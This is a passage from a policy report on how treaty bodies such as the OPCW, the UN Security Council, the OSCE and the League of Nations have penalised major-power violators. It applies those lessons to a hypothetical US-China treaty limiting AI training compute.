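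### How the treaty's own members punished Syria

Other governments moved the work to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the OPCW decision that ended the sequence, describes the remaining steps.

In April 2020 the new team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on and around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine dropped through the roof of a hospital. In July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used and where it had made and stored them. In October the director-general reported that Syria had done none of this. The matter then went to the conference of all the members, which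 can use Article XII of the convention to suspend the rights of a state that fails to correct a violation by the deadline.

On 21 April 2021, OPCW member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights (OPCW, *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2021). Russia and China voted against the proposal but could not stop it, because such a decision needs two thirds of the votes cast. Abstentions do not count, so the proposal had 85%. The OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021). The Russian Federation (2021) called it "truly a black day" for the organisation.

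The suspension took away Syria's vote, its right to stand for the Executive Council and its right to hold office. Syria could still speak and kept all its duties under the treaty. France, which led the proposal, stressed in a statement published by the OPCW (2021) that the aim was not to exclude Syria from the organisation's bodies. Syria Direct explained that full expulsion was not available. Reuters (2026) describes the suspension as "largely symbolic".

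Suspending Syria did not make President Bashar al-Assad's government comply. In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the old regime in *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025). Syria was suspended for almost four of those years. Cooperation began only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain its rights once it had done everything demanded of it. The members relaxed this condition in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Executive Council restore the rights in light of "any progress made". The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, DW reported. Abdulghany counts 67 sponsoring states in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

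### Ukraine: the violator in the chair

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 broke the UN Charter's ban on using force against another state. The Security Council voted the next day on a draft resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded a withdrawal. Eleven members voted in favour and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, but Russia vetoed it. Russia held the Council's rotating presidency that month, so the ambassador who cast the veto also chaired the meeting.

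On 27 February the Council voted on whether to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. The count was again eleven to one with three abstentions, but this motion was procedural, so the veto did not apply and it passed as Resolution 2623.

On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to adopt resolution ES-11/1, which deplored Russia's aggression and demanded that it withdraw. Two weeks later the International Court of Justice voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia ignored the order, although it was binding.

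Russia also lost seats in other organisations:

- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, expelled it on 16 March 2022.
- On 7 April the General Assembly suspended it from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. This needed two thirds of the votes cast. Russia announced the same day that it was leaving.
- In October 2022 it failed to win re-election to the governing council of the UN's civil aviation agency.
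- In November 2023 it lost its place on the OPCW's Executive Council in the same way.

The last two losses required no finding of guilt. Governments voted for other candidates in a secret ballot, which protected them from Russian retaliation. These losses embarrassed Russia and reduced its influence somewhat, but it is very unlikely that any of them affected a decision about the war.

Governments imposed the economically significant penalties on their own authority. The United States, the European Union, Japan and others froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves and restricted exports to Russia, including chips. The veto could not prevent these measures, but it left China and India with no legal duty to join them, and both bought more Russian oil.

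The size of the majority against Russia also depended on politics in other countries. In February 2023 the Assembly again demanded that Russia withdraw, with 141 votes in favor. Two years later, although the facts of the invasion had not changed, the United States had a new president and voted against a similar resolution, which passed with only 93 votes.

### What the General Assembly can do after a veto

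The emergency session on Ukraine used a procedure called Uniting for Peace. The Assembly created it in November 1950, in resolution 377 (V), after the Soviet Union, which had stayed away from the Council when the Korean War began, returned and blocked further action. If a split among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly can take up the matter. It can meet within 24 hours at the request of nine Council members or a majority of all UN members. It may then recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

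No state has to follow such a recommendation, and a company that loses a contract by complying cannot cite a Charter obligation, as it could after a Council decision. A recommendation can still help governments that want to act but need a public justification.

The closest precedent for an AI treaty is the embargo that the UN General Assembly recommended in May 1951, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War. It called on all states to stop sending China and North Korea arms, oil, atomic energy materials and other strategic goods. The United States and its allies applied the embargo, but the Soviet Union did not. A recommended embargo on advanced chips would probably divide suppliers in much the same way.

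Uniting for Peace has helped turn back permanent members once. After Israel invaded Egypt in 1956, Britain and France vetoed a call for restraint and then attacked Egypt themselves. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and created a UN force to supervise it, and British and French troops were gone by the end of December. But the United States also pressed Britain hard, refusing to support the pound until Britain agreed to leave. The Assembly gave the two governments a respectable way out, but they probably would not have taken it without the run on sterling.

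The Assembly added a smaller tool after the invasion of Ukraine. Resolution 76/262, which it adopted without a vote on 26 April 2022, requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto in the Council and debate the situation, unless an emergency session is already dealing with it. The vetoing state does not have to attend or give reasons, and the debate cannot overturn the veto. But holding the debate requires no vote, so a great power cannot block it by pressuring smaller countries.

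### North Korea: the sanctions stayed and the monitors went

The new rule was first used over North Korea. The Security Council has banned North Korean nuclear tests and ballistic missile launches since 2006, and by 2017 it had imposed some of the heaviest sanctions in its history. That December, the Council decided in Resolution 2397 that it "will take action" to cut the country's fuel imports further if North Korea launched another intercontinental-range missile.

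In 2017 the Security Council promised to restrict North Korea's petroleum supplies further if it launched another intercontinental ballistic missile. North Korea launched such missiles in 2022. On 26 May thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for tighter sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed them. The Council's earlier promise to impose measures on Syria if it used chemical weapons had failed in the same way. In June the General Assembly held its first debate under a new rule that requires one after every veto. China and Russia defended their votes, and the sanctions did not change.

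The existing sanctions did at least have a Panel of Experts to monitor them. Since 2009 it had investigated smuggling, front companies and cyber theft, and published detailed reports. Its members included a Russian and a Chinese national, which often slowed it down but made its findings hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia had wanted a time limit on the sanctions. By then it was also receiving North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, in breach of an arms embargo it had voted for, and the panel had been looking into the shipments. The panel closed on 30 April.

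The sanctions remained in force because they had no end date. To lift them, the Council would have to pass a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. In October 2024, those three and eight other countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea) set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the panel's work. Its first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. It described the arms shipments and deliveries of Russian oil above the UN limit.

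The replacement can publish what its members know, perhaps faster than a panel that needed Russian and Chinese agreement. But it has no UN mandate, and its eleven members are the United States and its partners, so a government that doesn't want to act can call the evidence partisan.

The North Korea case also shows, as the other cases do not, what happens when a permanent member breaks binding sanctions that the Council has imposed. Russia traded openly with North Korea and suffered no penalty from the Council. So an AI treaty could not rely on a legal duty alone to keep a great power from supplying its ally with chips, even if the Council had created that duty before the great power changed its mind.

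### Sending AI violations to the Council

Many proposals for an AI treaty borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for AI governance, points out that the agency cannot take action itself. Its board can report a violation to the Security Council, which decides what to do. Such a report led to sanctions on Iran, when no permanent member was willing to block them.

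An AI treaty with the same veto would work tolerably well against a smaller country with no powerful ally, but not against China or the United States. Before signing, some smaller countries would reasonably ask why they should accept penalties that the two main parties could never face.

In Resolutions 2118 and 2397, the Council specified a trigger and promised to act if it occurred, but each time one or two vetoes were enough to block action. Different wording would therefore not help much. To make the penalty certain, the parties would have to define it in the treaty and let it take effect without a further decision.

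Inspectors also need protection from the Council. Russia could end both the Syrian investigation and the North Korean panel because their mandates expired unless the Council renewed them. The OPCW's team did not need the Council's renewal because its authority came from the treaty's members. An AI treaty should therefore create a permanent inspectorate in its own text, with a budget that no single country can block and an explicit power to name the violator. The need for a Council vote can also protect enforcement, as with the sanctions on North Korea, which continue unless the Council votes to end them. The 2015 Iran deal's snapback was built on the same logic.

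A government can still keep permanent inspectors out. Syria refused access to the OPCW's investigators, but they reached their conclusions anyway, because a gas attack leaves survivors, contaminated soil and bomb fragments that the government does not fully control. A forbidden training run leaves no comparable evidence. Satellite images might show the building, power lines and cooling equipment, but these look much the same for a lawful run. The treaty would therefore need to make refusing an inspection a violation in itself.

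The treaty would also need a standard of proof. No inspectorate could meet Lavrov's standard of "100 per cent" against an uncooperative government. The OPCW acted on "reasonable grounds to believe", which is attainable but carries more risk of punishing an innocent state. That risk is acceptable when the penalty is the loss of a vote. For a chip embargo, the parties would probably want a stricter standard, and they should agree on it before any state is suspected of a violation.

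Suspending a violator's rights is the only formal penalty in these cases that was imposed despite a permanent member's opposition, and an AI treaty could copy it. But it requires a large membership. In a treaty between only the United States and China, neither could outvote the other. The US-Russian nuclear treaties had joint commissions that decided by consensus, as Wasil and colleagues note, so each side had a veto. Even in a treaty with a hundred members, a two-thirds majority may be harder to find against China or the United States than against Syria, which had little to offer other states or threaten them with.

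Suspending a violator's rights would also work only if the violator valued them. Losing its vote in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had little effect on Syria. An AI treaty could instead suspend the violator's access to inspection data about its rival, or to shared chips and models if the treaty provides them. Either would hurt more than losing a committee seat. But the violator might then see no reason to stay in the treaty. Russia quit the Human Rights Council when the UN General Assembly suspended it.

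The OPCW's procedure would fail an AI treaty most clearly by being too slow. The suspension came four years after the Ltamenah attacks. The formal steps alone, from the Executive Council's deadline to the final vote, took 286 days. At the rates given earlier, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 10^27 FLOP in that time, a hundred times a limit of 10^25.

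## Can a vote be designed so that the veto works against the violator?

The OPCW could suspend Syria because it has more than 190 members and takes such decisions by a two-thirds vote. That would not work in a body that requires consensus or gives great powers a veto, so diplomats have tried taking away the accused state's vote. They have also tried letting every state vote but having the penalty start automatically unless members vote to stop it, so a veto can only block the attempt to stop it. The second design restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections. A year later, Russia and China still refused to treat the sanctions as law, and the UN had nobody monitoring compliance.

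### Taking away the accused state's vote

The UN Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully has almost no effect, because the Charter does not specify who decides whether a matter is a dispute or who the parties are. Security Council members have mostly ignored the rule since 1960, when Argentina did not take part in the vote on its complaint that Israeli agents had kidnapped the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires. After Russia vetoed the draft resolution on Ukraine in February 2022, Norway's ambassador said that Russia, as a party, should have abstained, but the veto stood.

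The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, wrote a clearer rule. Its members were the United States, Canada, almost all of Europe and the former Soviet states, and any of them could normally block a decision. In January 1992 their ministers agreed in Prague that the conference could act without a state's consent if that state was responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of the conference's commitments. This rule, known as consensus minus one, limited the penalties to political steps outside the violator's territory.

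Six months later the conference used the rule to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. In 1993 Yugoslavia refused to let the conference's observer missions in Kosovo, Sandžak and Vojvodina stay while it was suspended, and they left that July. It returned to the organisation only in November 2000, after the fall of Slobodan Milošević. An AI treaty that suspended China or the United States could easily lose its inspectors there in the same way, and inspectors would matter far more to it than observers did to a conference on human rights.

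The suspension also depended on Yugoslavia's isolation. Russia, then on good terms with the West, did not block it. Russia kept its own seat after it invaded Ukraine thirty years later. Suspending it by consensus minus one would have required the agreement of Belarus, and Russian troops were attacking from Belarusian territory.

The European Union had the same trouble with Poland and Hungary. Under Article 7 of its founding treaty, the EU can suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously and persistently breaches its basic values, such as the rule of law. The heads of government must first agree unanimously that the breach exists, with the accused member excluded from the vote. The European Commission began the preliminary stage against Poland in December 2017, mainly over political control of the courts, and the European Parliament did the same against Hungary in September 2018. Each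 government promised to vote against penalties on the other. One such vote was enough to block the process, so the leaders never held the unanimous vote on either country. The Commission closed the Polish case in May 2024, after Polish voters had changed their government.

The EU made more progress by withholding money. In December 2022 its governments froze about €6.3 billion of funds for Hungary under a separate regulation that requires only a qualified majority, so Hungary and one ally could not block the decision.

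Consensus minus one would work badly for an AI treaty. If the United States and China were the only parties, the accuser would be the only voter. In a wider treaty, either country would need just one loyal ally among the members to block a decision against it.

### How snapback reverses the veto

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto the sanctions' return. Excluding Russia and China was out of the question, so the negotiators changed what the Council would be voting on. Paragraphs 11 to 13 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) set out the procedure, known as snapback:

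1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of something it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. Any Council member may then table a draft resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council must vote on that draft within 30 days of the complaint. The usual rule applies: nine votes in favour and no veto.
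4. If the draft fails, six old sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day. The complaining state can stop this by telling the Council before then that the problem is resolved.

Sievers and Daws (2015) report in *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact* that some diplomats called the provision "reversing the power of the veto". Any permanent member can veto an ordinary resolution to restore sanctions, but under snapback one permanent member can restore them by vetoing a resolution to continue sanctions relief.

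The reversal also makes an abstention in effect a vote for sanctions, even if the government abstains to stay neutral. The draft needs nine votes, so if seven of the fifteen members withhold theirs, the sanctions return without any veto.

John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, objected in 2015 that other countries could use the precedent to get round an American veto. Sievers and Daws answer that a reversed veto has to enter the Council through an ordinary substantive resolution, which any permanent member can block. They are right, so the rule can't be imposed on a great power that holds a veto. The five permanent members accepted it in advance because the likely violator was Iran, and even then they added a paragraph denying that it set a precedent. An American or Chinese government would have to accept a rule that could be used against itself. This is conceivable, since both countries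 have accepted a stricter form in trade law, where a ruling stands unless every member rejects it.

Aside from voting, snapback had the drawback that using it would probably end the limits it was meant to protect. The resolution records Iran's warning that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop performing its side of the deal. This partly explains why the European governments waited so long. By France's account, Iran had been dropping its commitments since 2019, and the Europeans complained in August 2025, seven weeks before the arrangement was due to expire.

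### The American attempt of 2020

The United States was the first country to try snapback, in August 2020, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lodged a complaint against Iran. President Trump had withdrawn the country from the deal in May 2018.

The United States argued, in a paper circulated by the UN Security Council (2020), that the deal was only a non-binding political arrangement, so leaving it could not change the resolution. The resolution named the United States as a participant, and participants had the right to complain. Indonesia disagreed in a *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Indonesia* (2020), arguing that a state that had withdrawn could not invoke snapback, so the American letter did not count as a notification.

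Thirteen of the fifteen members, all but the United States and the Dominican Republic, wrote to object, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020). On 25 August the ambassador of Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency that month, told the Council that he could take no further action because members were so divided. Niger took over in September and kept to that position, as The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020) reports. The Council never voted on a draft to continue the relief. The United States still announced that the sanctions were back, but almost nobody acted on this, and the next administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

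The American reading had some support in the text. Paragraph 10 lists the United States by name, and paragraph 12 restores the sanctions if the Council "does not adopt" a resolution, which is what happened. The American attempt failed because a reversed veto takes effect only if other governments accept that a valid complaint has been made. Thirteen governments could not veto the penalty, so they refused to recognise the complaint. Britain, France and Germany were among them, and five years later Russia and China used the same tactic against those three.

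### The European complaint of 2025

Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day period on 28 August 2025 (The Algemeiner, *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions*, 2025). They had stayed in the deal, so they had much better standing than the United States. South Korea, as Council president, put forward the required draft on 8 September (Security Council Report, 2025).

The deadline led to some bargaining. Iran signed an agreement on inspections with the IAEA on 9 September. The Europeans offered to extend the arrangement if Iran resumed cooperation with the inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. The Europeans did not think Iran had done enough. France complained that Iran would not be open about where 450 kilograms of the uranium was.

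UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* gives the result of the Council's 19 September vote as four in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had a veto. South Korea said it abstained to encourage diplomacy, but its abstention did not count towards the nine votes needed to keep the relief in place.

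A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months to allow more talks. That draft failed by the same vote (UN Press, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*), and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

Russia and China objected that the Europeans were themselves in breach of the deal and that the trouble had started with the American withdrawal. According to CFJC Today's *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions ahead of deadline*, the Russian ambassador called the Council "a tool for their bad faith play". A paper circulated by the United Nations (2025) argued that a complaint had to start in the deal's own dispute procedure before it could reach the Council. Britain replied that the resolution required only notification by a participant that believed there was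 significant non-performance.

Britain's reading was the better one, which should worry anyone who wants to copy the rule. A complainant only has to believe that a violation has occurred to start the countdown. In paragraph 11, the Council "expresses its intention" to consider the views of the states involved and of an advisory board, but the countdown continues regardless of those views.

After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." On this view, the resolution expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, and the sanctions ended with it for good. But paragraph 9 cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the sanctions returned in September, and no court is assigned to decide.

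### A year of sanctions without monitors

Before the sanctions returned, Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran expert in Washington quoted by RFE/RL (2025), said he would judge snapback by whether the United States and the Europeans could recreate a panel of experts to deal with enforcement. They have not done this, so snapback has failed by his standard.

The old resolutions set up a Council committee to run the sanctions and a panel to investigate smuggling, and appointments to both need consensus. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says the committee had no chair because Council members could not agree on the year's committee chairs. In April 2026 China and Russia apparently opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies, and rejected the candidates for the panel. In March they had also held up the Council's whole monthly programme because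 it included a briefing on the committee's work. The United States, which was president that month, got the briefing onto the agenda by a procedural vote of eleven to two with two abstentions.

The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. On 17 September, eleven Security Council members voted to renew it, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the renewal. The panel had never had any members, because the Council had spent a year failing to agree on them (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The committee has no fixed term (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*), so a veto cannot close it in the same way. The American delegation said it would now concentrate on getting a chair appointed and the list updated (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security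 Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*), but Russia and China can obstruct both.

Two weeks after the veto, Britain's ambassador told the General Assembly that the sanctions were still "binding on every Member State" (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force Despite Panel*, 2026). The same day, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) described an American push for a new group of countries to monitor the sanctions, like the one that replaced the panel on North Korea.

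Snapback reversed the effect of the veto only for the decision to bring back the old resolutions. Decisions about experts, chairs and names stayed under the old rules. Better drafting could close some of that gap by making the expert panel permanent and letting the Secretary-General appoint its members unless the Council voted against them. That would produce better reports, but it would not make Russian or Chinese customs officers search cargo bound for Iran.

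It is nearly impossible to tell whether the UN sanctions changed what Iran did. In October 2026 Britain's ambassador said that Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and that the IAEA could not verify where it was. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before the complaint, and went to war with Iran in February 2026. Both events probably mattered more than the return of six UN resolutions. American sanctions had already been in force since 2018, and the EU restored its own within days of snapback. The UN measures mostly added an obligation for other countries, and the two most important of those countries denied that they were bound by it.

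### Inspections that go ahead by default

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same idea to gathering evidence. Any member may request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

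This design is better than snapback in one important respect, because third parties decide whether the complaint is abusive, whereas under snapback an accuser that is a permanent member can cast the decisive vote. But to escape inspection, a great power would have to persuade 31 of those third parties within half a day. The Council can also consider making a state that abused the procedure pay some of the inspection's costs.

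No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since it came into force in 1997, even though several have openly accused others of keeping chemical weapons. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, but it asked the OPCW to test samples from Salisbury rather than to carry out an inspection in Russia. Governments have good reasons to hold back. The request has to name a place, which may expose an intelligence source, and the target may respond with a request of its own. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim it has been cleared.

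The inspectors might well find nothing. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and may then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the agreed perimeter. "Managed access" rules also let the state cover sensitive equipment and log off computer systems. Chemical residues can survive five days of cleaning, but logging off the computers would hide much of what an AI inspector had come to see. In those five days, 100,000 H100s could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the rates given earlier. An AI treaty could keep the voting rule, but would need to cut the delay to hours and forbid anyone to switch off the machines.

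A harder problem is that states don't use challenge inspections. The possibility of an inspection might deter cheating even if nobody requests one, but it did not deter Syria from keeping part of its chemical weapons programme. An AI treaty could give each party a yearly quota of short-notice inspections that it is expected to use, so that a request would no longer amount to an accusation.

### If the United States and China each complained

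Suppose a US-China AI treaty forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP and includes a snapback rule, which restores suspended sanctions after a violation. The Security Council already had sanctions on Iran that it could suspend and restore, but it has never imposed any on the United States or China, so the treaty would have to create an equivalent. For example, the United States could relax its chip export controls, and China could relax its controls on rare earths. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could also join and promise to stop selling chips and chipmaking machines to any party that loses this relief. A fifteen-member treaty council would vote under the Security Council's rule, with vetoes for the United States and China.

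Suppose the United States complains that China is training a forbidden model on a hidden cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents. By day 10 someone has tabled a draft to continue China's relief. By day 30 the council votes, and the United States vetoes the draft, which fails even if all fourteen other members support it. American controls return and the other suppliers must stop selling. China's veto is useless because it could only block China's own relief. But the cluster passes 10^25 FLOP on about day 15 and twice that by day 30, and the embargo does not affect the chips already in it.

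Now suppose China complains about a hidden American cluster. By the same steps, China votes no and the United States loses its relief. China can restore its rare-earth controls the same day, but the rest of the penalty depends on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which would have to cut off a country they rely on for their defence. They would be tempted to find the complaint invalid, as thirteen Council members did with another complaint in 2020. American companies also design most of the leading AI chips, so an embargo on chips alone would hurt the United States much less than China. Even though the voting rule treats the two powers equally, the penalty depends on who makes what and who is allied to whom. It would depend less on suppliers' willingness to act if the chips had licences that lapsed unless someone renewed them.

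Neither complaint needed evidence. If the American one is true, China can still retaliate with its own the next morning, and the United States cannot stop it. Both sides would lose their relief within a day of each other, and the treaty would be worth very little to either. A government that had tired of the limits could also file a complaint and blame its rival for the collapse. If the treaty ran through the Security Council, Russia could also veto continued relief once any party had complained, and it might want to.

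False complaints are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to be punished whatever it does has no reason to comply. The condition for deterrence given earlier, p × C > G (the chance of the penalty times its cost must exceed the gain from cheating), assumes that a complying state goes unpunished. If a complying state suffers the penalty with chance q, the condition becomes (p − q) × C > G. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, C must exceed 1.25 times G. If bad-faith complaints push q up to 0.6, C must be more than three times G.

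The obvious safeguard is to count a complaint only after the inspectorate has confirmed the breach or the accused has refused an inspection. It could also help to adopt the chemical weapons rule, under which neither of the two powers would vote on whether an inspection request was abusive. But each new condition gives the accused something else to dispute, and in 2020 the dispute was over whether a letter counted as valid notification. The condition should therefore be a fact that is easy to check, such as whether inspectors were inside a building within 24 hours of asking.

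## Have automatic penalties worked against major powers?

The Security Council designed snapback for use against Iran, which has no veto. Three other systems set penalties for violations in advance and then had to apply them to a major power: the League of Nations to Italy in 1935, the World Trade Organization (WTO) to the United States, and the European Union's deficit rules to France and Germany. None of these states could block the penalty with its own vote. Italy was under sanctions for eight months and still won its war. The United States has sometimes given in to authorised retaliation, and France and Germany have never paid a fine. In each system, punishment was automatic at one stage, but governments could still choose whether to punish at another.

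### Italy and the League of Nations

The League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN, had a stronger penalty clause than any in the UN Charter. Under Article 16 of its Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises to try peaceful settlement first had "ipso facto" committed an act of war against all the others, according to the US State Department's annotated text, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. The other members undertook "immediately" to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it. The League's Council could recommend military forces, but the economic penalty needed no decision, so a great power could not veto it.

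Governments soon reconsidered the automatic penalty. In October 1921 the League's Assembly adopted amendments under which the Council would give an opinion on whether a breach had occurred, recommend a starting date for the penalty and let particular countries delay applying it. *Proposed Amendments to the Covenant of the League of Nations*, a commentary on these changes, described Article 16 as "practically rewritten". The Assembly recommended the amendments and some related resolutions as "rules for guidance" until the amendments came into force, which they never did. Under one of these resolutions, each member was to decide for itself whether a breach had occurred, so the automatic penalty now depended on about fifty separate decisions.

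Japan benefited first. In February 1933 the League of Nations Assembly condemned its occupation of Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against, which did not count. But the Assembly never declared that Japan had resorted to war, and no sanctions followed.

The League Council found Italy's case harder to avoid. Italy had a permanent seat on the Council, and on 3 October 1935 it invaded Ethiopia, another League member. The minutes are in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs. On 7 October the Council voted on a report on the dispute. Italy voted no, but neither its vote nor Ethiopia's counted, so the president declared the report adopted unanimously on the votes of the thirteen other members. The members then agreed, over another Italian objection, that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant.

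Two days later the Assembly's president told delegates that he would not hold a vote: "What is required is the assent of each Government individually." He treated silence as agreement. Apart from Italy, only Austria, Hungary and Albania refused.

After Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, a League of Nations coordinating committee agreed an arms embargo on 11 October, a ban on loans three days later, and bans on Italian imports and some exports to Italy on 19 October. The economic sanctions took effect on 18 November, according to ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*. That was 46 days after the invasion, which was quick for diplomacy, but a large computing cluster could finish a prohibited training run in less time.

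Most members joined. By the end of January 1936 their replies stood as follows:

| Measure | Governments that accepted it | Governments that reported it in force |
|---|---|---|
| Arms embargo | 52 | 50 |
| Ban on loans and credit | 52 | 48 |
| Ban on Italian imports | 50 | 44 |
| Ban on some exports to Italy | 51 | 47 |

Albania, Austria, Hungary and Paraguay took no part in the League's sanctions, and Switzerland did not apply the ban on imports. Germany, Japan and the United States were outside the League. The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, declined in advance to consider joint sanctions. His government stopped arms sales to both sides but wanted to "follow our course independently".

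### Why Italy kept its oil

The export ban covered only goods whose supply League members mostly controlled. According to the minutes published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, Spain complained that it could not sell Italy iron ore, but any country could sell Italy iron and steel. The French delegate replied that too much of the world's steel, oil and copper came from outside the League for an embargo on them to work.

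On 2 November the Canadian delegate, Walter Riddell, proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel to the list. The committee accepted the proposal four days later but set no start date, agreeing only that the ban would begin once "the conditions necessary to render this extension effective" existed. The Canadian government disowned Riddell's proposal in early December.

An oil embargo on Italy depended mainly on American cooperation. Brandon University's *Collective failure* explains that US neutrality law gave President Franklin Roosevelt no power to ban oil exports, and that American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. A US diplomatic cable on ibiblio predicted that League members would find an embargo "morally imperative" if the United States cut its shipments. The League was waiting for the United States to act, but the US government did not want to be seen following the League.

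In a report of 12 February 1936, a committee of oil experts estimated that Italy used about 3.5 million tons of oil a year and had two and a half to three months' supply in stock. An embargo by every supplier would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective. League members could achieve the same result if the United States limited its exports to Italy to their level before 1935, when it had supplied less than 7% of Italy's oil. Without that limit, Italy would still get oil, though with more difficulty and at a higher price.

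These estimates suggest the delay mattered a great deal. If the oil embargo had started with the other sanctions on 18 November, it would have become fully effective between mid-February and early March. The Italians beat the last large Ethiopian army at the end of March and entered the capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May. An embargo started on the day of the experts' report would have become fully effective after the capital fell.

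An oil embargo might still have failed. Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* argues that a League ban on crude oil would not have worked without the United States, and that Italy had already built up enough military supplies to win. However, the published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006), finds that Italy was vulnerable if the ban also covered the residues left after refining. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that oil sanctions would have forced him to retreat from Ethiopia "within a week". The story comes from the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter and fits badly with the experts' estimate of Italian stocks.

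The British and French governments also had political reasons to keep oil out of the sanctions. Three weeks before the invasion, their ministers had privately ruled out "everything that might lead to war", and they feared that Mussolini would treat an oil embargo as a reason to attack. Both wanted Italy's help against Germany. In December the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, proposed giving Italy a large part of Ethiopia. Hoare resigned after the plan leaked.

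His successor, Anthony Eden, supported an oil embargo on 2 March 1936. According to a record in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, he had "no definite information" shortly beforehand about whether France would agree. According to ibiblio, German troops occupied the Rhineland on 7 March. Neither Britain nor France wanted to lose Italy as well. The League lifted the sanctions on 15 July, ten weeks after Addis Ababa fell, but Italy still announced its withdrawal from the League the following year.

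Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant required a complete break in relations, but governments used their discretion to replace it with a list of sanctions that omitted the goods the Italian army needed most. In an AI treaty, the equivalent would be an embargo that exempted advanced chips or the machines that make them. To prevent this, the treaty itself would have to list the goods, and the main suppliers would have to join before anyone broke it. Article 16 did have one provision worth copying, a promise that members would help one another with the losses from sanctions. By January 1936, 46 governments had accepted a plan for doing so. The Dutch or South Korean government would find it easier to stop sales to China if other countries had promised to share the losses.

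### The expulsion of the Soviet Union

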